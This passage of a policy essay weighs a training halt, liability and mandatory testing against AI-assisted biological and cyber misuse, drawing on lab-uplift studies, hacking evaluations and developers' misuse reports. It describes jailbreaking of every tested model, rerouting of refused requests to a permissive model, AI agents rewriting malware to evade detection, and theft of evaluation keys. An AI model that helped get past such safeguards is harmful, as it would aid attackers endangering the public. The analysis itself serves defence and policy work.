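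A limit on raw operations would be easier to enforce but would not account for better methods. Regulators would therefore also have to test the models at each step and delay the next step if the safeguards failed. The AI Futures Project's minimum shares of compute could serve the same purpose if officials relaxed them as the tests allowed.

A gradual restart is harder for a country that stopped alone. It would most likely restart because a rival was about to catch up, which is when it would be most tempted to use the whole overhang at once. To restart in steps, it would have to begin while it still had a few months' lead, and politics may prevent that. AI Impacts notes that the coalition behind a temporary ban usually still exists when the ban is due to expire, while the industry has often lost money and influence by then. Without a visible emergency, Congress might find it easier to extend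 the halt than to end it in time.

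## Which policy would do most against catastrophic misuse

An attacker who wants help from a capable model can use an American company's service, download an open-weight model, go to a foreign provider, or steal a model. A law that closes one route helps only to the extent that the model it blocks is more capable than the best one the attacker can still get. How much that difference matters depends on what models can do for an attacker, and the evidence on this is much clearer for hacking than for biology.

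### What the biology experiments found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that does not cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to work with the internet and the leading AI models, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

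Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the size of any effect is very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the true figure could be from 0.7 to 2.6.

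A reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio casts doubt on many readers' conclusion that hands-on skill is a strong barrier. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks for a task that began with a choice of materials. The original analysis counted 56 people as having ordered the right materials, but many of them had also ordered wrong ones, which they then used. Only 29 people used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The models had often given bad advice, including several mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

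If all 60 people who ordered materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, much of the failure came from the models, which improve faster than beginners' laboratory skills.

AI helps far more with work done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. On one test of virology troubleshooting, experts averaged 22%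 and novices with AI 28%, while the latest models scored 55 to 61% without human help, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of this kind with 2026 models, so we have to rely on the developers' own assessments. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rates its newest models High for biological and chemical risk, which in OpenAI's system means a model might help someone with basic training create a known threat. The next rating up, Critical, includes helping experts create new threats. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that two pandemic specialists tried to get ideas for new threats from a version without safeguards and found it weak at this. Anthropic says it could once show that its models were well short of being able to help meaningfully with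 dangerous research, but can no longer give that assurance.

Experts also disagree about whom AI would help most. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that biological attacks are rare partly because people who want to commit them seldom have the skills, so a model that trained beginners could make them much more common. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest methods need only basic laboratory skills. But Filippa Lentzos of King's College London says AI adds to existing expertise, and experts quoted in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* consider organisations that already have laboratories the more immediate danger. A policy aimed at beginners would do little about those organisations, which can afford their own computers and models.

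### What models can do in a cyberattack

Britain's AI Security Institute has built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, from first reconnaissance to full control. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. The model averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model. The simulated network had no staff trying to stop the attack, so a well-defended company would be harder to take over.

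Small improvements at each step can greatly raise a model's chance of completing a long attack of this kind. If a model succeeds at each of 32 steps 95% of the time, it completes the whole attack in 19% of attempts. At 98% per step, it completes 52%. A new model that seems only slightly better on separate tasks can therefore be much more dangerous when it combines them.

Progress since then has been fast. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 could find vulnerabilities and write parts of an attack but did not reach the company's Critical level for hacking. GPT-6 Astra reached that level in September. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts in a test based on recently disclosed Chrome flaws, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The 15 hardest challenges, against fully protected targets,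 remained unsolved.

Attackers already use weaker models than these. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents watched for security products that detected its malware, then rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations and used AI to search for unknown software flaws around the clock. One of their programmes found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

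These cases involved spying, theft and extortion, and none came close to mass casualties. They show that AI lets small groups run operations that used to require many specialists, but they are weaker evidence that such groups could, for example, shut down a country's hospitals. Anthropic can also see only misuse on its own service. Someone running an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with any AI company, so published cases probably understate this kind of misuse.

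### Attacks through an American company's service

The misuse that Anthropic describes involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its most powerful ones, except in one case of illicit distillation. All of these models would stay on sale during a training halt. A construction freeze might eventually raise their prices, but price matters little to a criminal with stolen access. One activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The AI Futures Project's simplest pause, which would send all of a company's compute to outside customers, could make existing models cheaper for attackers.

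For misuse that is already possible, safeguards therefore matter more than when the next model is released. Safeguards have improved but can still be broken. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the AI Security Institute said it had found a way round the safeguards of every system it had tested, though the effort varied greatly. For biological misuse, its experts needed about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

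Later tests show that this progress can reverse. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology requests, while the best models refuse more than 90%. In early tests, the GPT-6.2 models were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get around their rules, and OpenAI then adjusted them. A new model can be more capable but less well protected than the one it replaces, which is a good reason to test each one.

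Imperfect safeguards are useful if they push people towards weaker models. Anthropic describes a researcher, in a region it does not serve, who spent weeks planning experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Its filters blocked this work on its better models, so the researcher used two of its weakest, which gave mostly clerical help. Anthropic does not claim that the researcher meant harm.

Another of its cases involved a platform that served virologists in regions where Anthropic does not operate and got around the regional blocks. When Claude refused a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. One company's stricter safeguards cannot limit access to other companies' permissive models, but if all leading American companies had to meet the same standard, the platform would have had fewer such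 models to choose from.

Mandatory testing could enforce a common standard and might catch problems like one found in a recent voluntary test. SecureBio received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio found that once OpenAI switched off the product's outer filters, the model rarely refused requests for help with evading the checks on orders of synthetic DNA. It reported this on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every such request. The complete product had refused them throughout, so the correction mainly protects against misuse if the outer filters fail. The assessment took 18 days, well within the 30-day review that Gottheimer and Lawler propose.

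Testing a model before release cannot stop misuse through resellers or stolen keys. Liability could help, because a developer that expected to pay for an attack would have a reason to check its customers' identities and watch for suspicious use every day. This would work better under strict liability than under rules that let the developer blame the criminal. Liability could also make companies more secretive. Anthropic voluntarily published cases of misuse, and a victim's lawyer could cite them as proof that the company should have foreseen the next attack. Congress could avoid this by barring such reports as evidence, as long as companies still had to pay for the harm.

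### Open-weight models

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the American start-up Reflection, describes an open-weight model that refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. As with any open-weight model, a determined attacker can train the refusals away. Reflection cannot see what people do with their copies or ban people who misuse them.

Beam might also escape several of the proposed laws. For a model of this kind, a common estimate of the main training stage is:

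total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters active at a time × words and word fragments in the training text

Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the 10^25 threshold for the Sanders–Casar pause. Four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500 chips may have taken the total above 10^25, but probably not above 10^26, where the FRONTIER Act begins to apply. Congress could cover models like Beam by requiring tests for open-weight models at a lower threshold than for closed ones. This would be reasonable because a company can fix a closed model after release but cannot recall an open one.

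For the same reason, testing before release is most valuable for open-weight models. Testers should compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as a search engine, as well as with the latest open model. In a small trial of biological planning, Reflection found no statistically significant difference between Beam and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3, which suggests that Beam adds little danger to what is already available. But if every developer compares its model only with the latest open one, many small increases in danger can add up without anyone objecting.

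A training halt would stop American companies from publishing stronger open-weight models if its threshold was low enough. But every existing copy would stay in use, and Chinese open-weight models catch up with the best American models within months.

Liability might have a larger effect on American open-weight developers than on companies that sell access. Reflection, for example, has few ways to reduce its risk after it releases a model. If it had to pay for catastrophic misuse, it would probably release only models it thought harmless, or none. But the person who removes a model's safeguards and uploads the result may be anonymous and have no money, so making only that person liable would deter almost nobody.

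Specialised biology models can be small, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, so they may also escape limits meant for frontier systems. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used models trained on genetic sequences to design viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. The danger is easy to exaggerate at present, though. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026), the blogger eukaryote compares the result to training a model on many copies of a famous poem and then admiring its ability to write something very similar.

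### Foreign providers

American law does least against the misuse of Chinese models. A halt in the United States doesn't require a Chinese company to stop selling access, and existing Chinese models are often easier to misuse than American ones. The halt could slow the next Chinese models more than testing or liability would, because Chinese developers would have less to copy, but that makes no difference to an attacker who needs only the help that current models give.

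Congress could require foreign companies to submit their models for testing before selling them in the United States. Large providers that want American customers might agree, but an attacker could still use a foreign account or a provider with no American business. The China FIREWALL Act, which Gottheimer introduced in October with the New York Republican Nick LaLota, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices, MeriTalk reported. The ban could protect officials from a model with hidden flaws, but it would not stop anyone from using the same model to attack them.

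Liability has a similar limit. A U.S. court can rarely collect from a foreign company that has no offices or customers in the United States, and liability cannot deter a foreign government that wants its own hackers to have the best tools. The AI LEAD Act's rule for developers outside the court's reach helps victims only if an American company deployed the model, and a hacker abroad can use the model without going through such a company.

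### Theft

Someone who steals a model's parameters can remove its safeguards, just as the user of an open-weight model can. But the stolen model may be the most capable in the world, and the thief is likely to be a state. A state with a stolen model is a serious danger in cyberwarfare. It is less likely to release a pathogen that could spread to its own population, though the model might help a weapons programme.

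A training halt has its clearest advantage against catastrophic misuse, because nobody can steal a model that was never trained. But companies' existing models would still be worth stealing, so a halt would need to come with security requirements.

Mandatory testing can include security checks, but it also gives more people access to unreleased models. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who broke into an AI vendor's evaluation system, took the access keys it held, and then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, trying to reach an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt failed, but a testing law would send unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards, to more organisations, and each would become a target. This is a reason to have a government agency with classified networks run the most sensitive tests, or to run them on the developer's own premises.

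Liability would encourage better security if a developer had to pay for harm a thief caused with its model. But the harm might occur years later in another country, and investigators might never discover which model the attacker had used. A fine for poor security would be more reliable because the government could impose it before any theft. Access keys are usually stolen from a customer's computer, so the law would have to decide whether the customer or the developer should have prevented the theft.

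### Defences that work on every route

The best argument for a halt as a measure against misuse is that it would delay more capable models. GPT-6.2 Astra came out only 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and its success rate in the browser test was 22 percentage points higher. A halt in September would have kept GPT-6.2 Astra, the better tool for attacks, off the market and away from people who can get around safeguards. It would also have given governments and companies more time to prepare for models at that level.

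A halt could improve software security if it ended before foreign models passed the American ones, but a longer halt would probably weaken it. A given model can find only a limited number of flaws in a program. If American models stopped improving, defenders could use them to search important software thoroughly and install the repairs before foreign models caught up. With a six-month lead and the earlier half-speed assumption, defenders would have about a year. Once foreign models were better, attackers would start finding flaws that the defenders' tools could not.

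Testing and liability can also take tools away from defenders. By OpenAI's own account, its tighter limits on GPT-6.2 make the models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Liability could push developers to tighten limits further, since a company would pay for attacks its model assisted but receive nothing for attacks its model prevented. The usual remedy is to give vetted security researchers fuller access than the public, which works best for large organisations. A small hospital with one technician may not qualify, or may not know that such access exists.

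Preparation also needs money, because a year's halt would do little for water systems and hospitals if nobody paid to repair their software in the meantime. MeriTalk reported that Senate appropriators have proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, in the 2027 financial year. That is about 3% more than the year before. The federal plan would spend at least $5 million on AI-assisted testing of civilian agencies' defences.

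In biology, the most useful defence against many attacks is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The supplier compares each order with dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. This works the same way whether the customer used ChatGPT, an open-weight model or a textbook, so it covers all four routes. It does not help against poisons such as ricin, which comes from a plant. The United States recently imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and experts have given them measured approval, according to a Science report listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

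Screening will have to improve as models do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports that AI agents did better than the median human expert at a task that involved evading screening. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Sella Nevo of RAND says there is an opportunity now to build preventive systems, and RAND warns that no single safeguard will be enough. A halt would give this work more time, though a year might not be enough, and governments can do all of it without one.

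### The routes compared

The table covers a training halt. A construction freeze would do less on every route at first.

| How the attacker gets a model | Training halt | Liability | Mandatory testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company's service | Keeps better models off the market; existing ones stay on sale | Gives the company a reason to monitor customers | Finds weak safeguards before release; misses resellers and stolen keys |
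| Open-weight model | Stops stronger American releases above the threshold; existing copies remain | Deters companies with assets, but not anonymous publishers | Offers the last chance to stop a dangerous release; misses models below the threshold |
| Foreign provider | Slows developers who copy American models | Reaches only companies with American assets or partners | Reaches only models sold in the United States |
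| Theft | Leaves no better model to steal; existing ones remain | Encourages security, but does not deter the thief | Can check security, but gives more people access |

Mandatory testing would do most against the misuse that Anthropic has documented, because the attackers used released American models and better safeguards would have made their work harder. To work well, testing has to continue after release. Liability is a useful addition, mainly because it gives companies a reason to act between tests, but it is a poor substitute where one attack could kill so many people that no company could pay the damages.

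A training halt would do more than liability or mandatory testing against a future model that gave attackers a dangerous new ability, provided that foreign developers were well behind. The case for a halt is weaker in cybersecurity, where released models can already carry out much of an attack and defenders need good tools too. It is stronger in biology, because a pandemic cannot be fixed like a software flaw and today's models may not yet be good enough to make a beginner dangerous. But a new model can improve in one area without improving in the other. SecureBio found no clear improvement in biological ability between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, while hacking ability rose sharply. A halt based on compute could not have taken that difference into account, whereas a regulator with good tests and the power to block a release could have acted on the hacking result alone.
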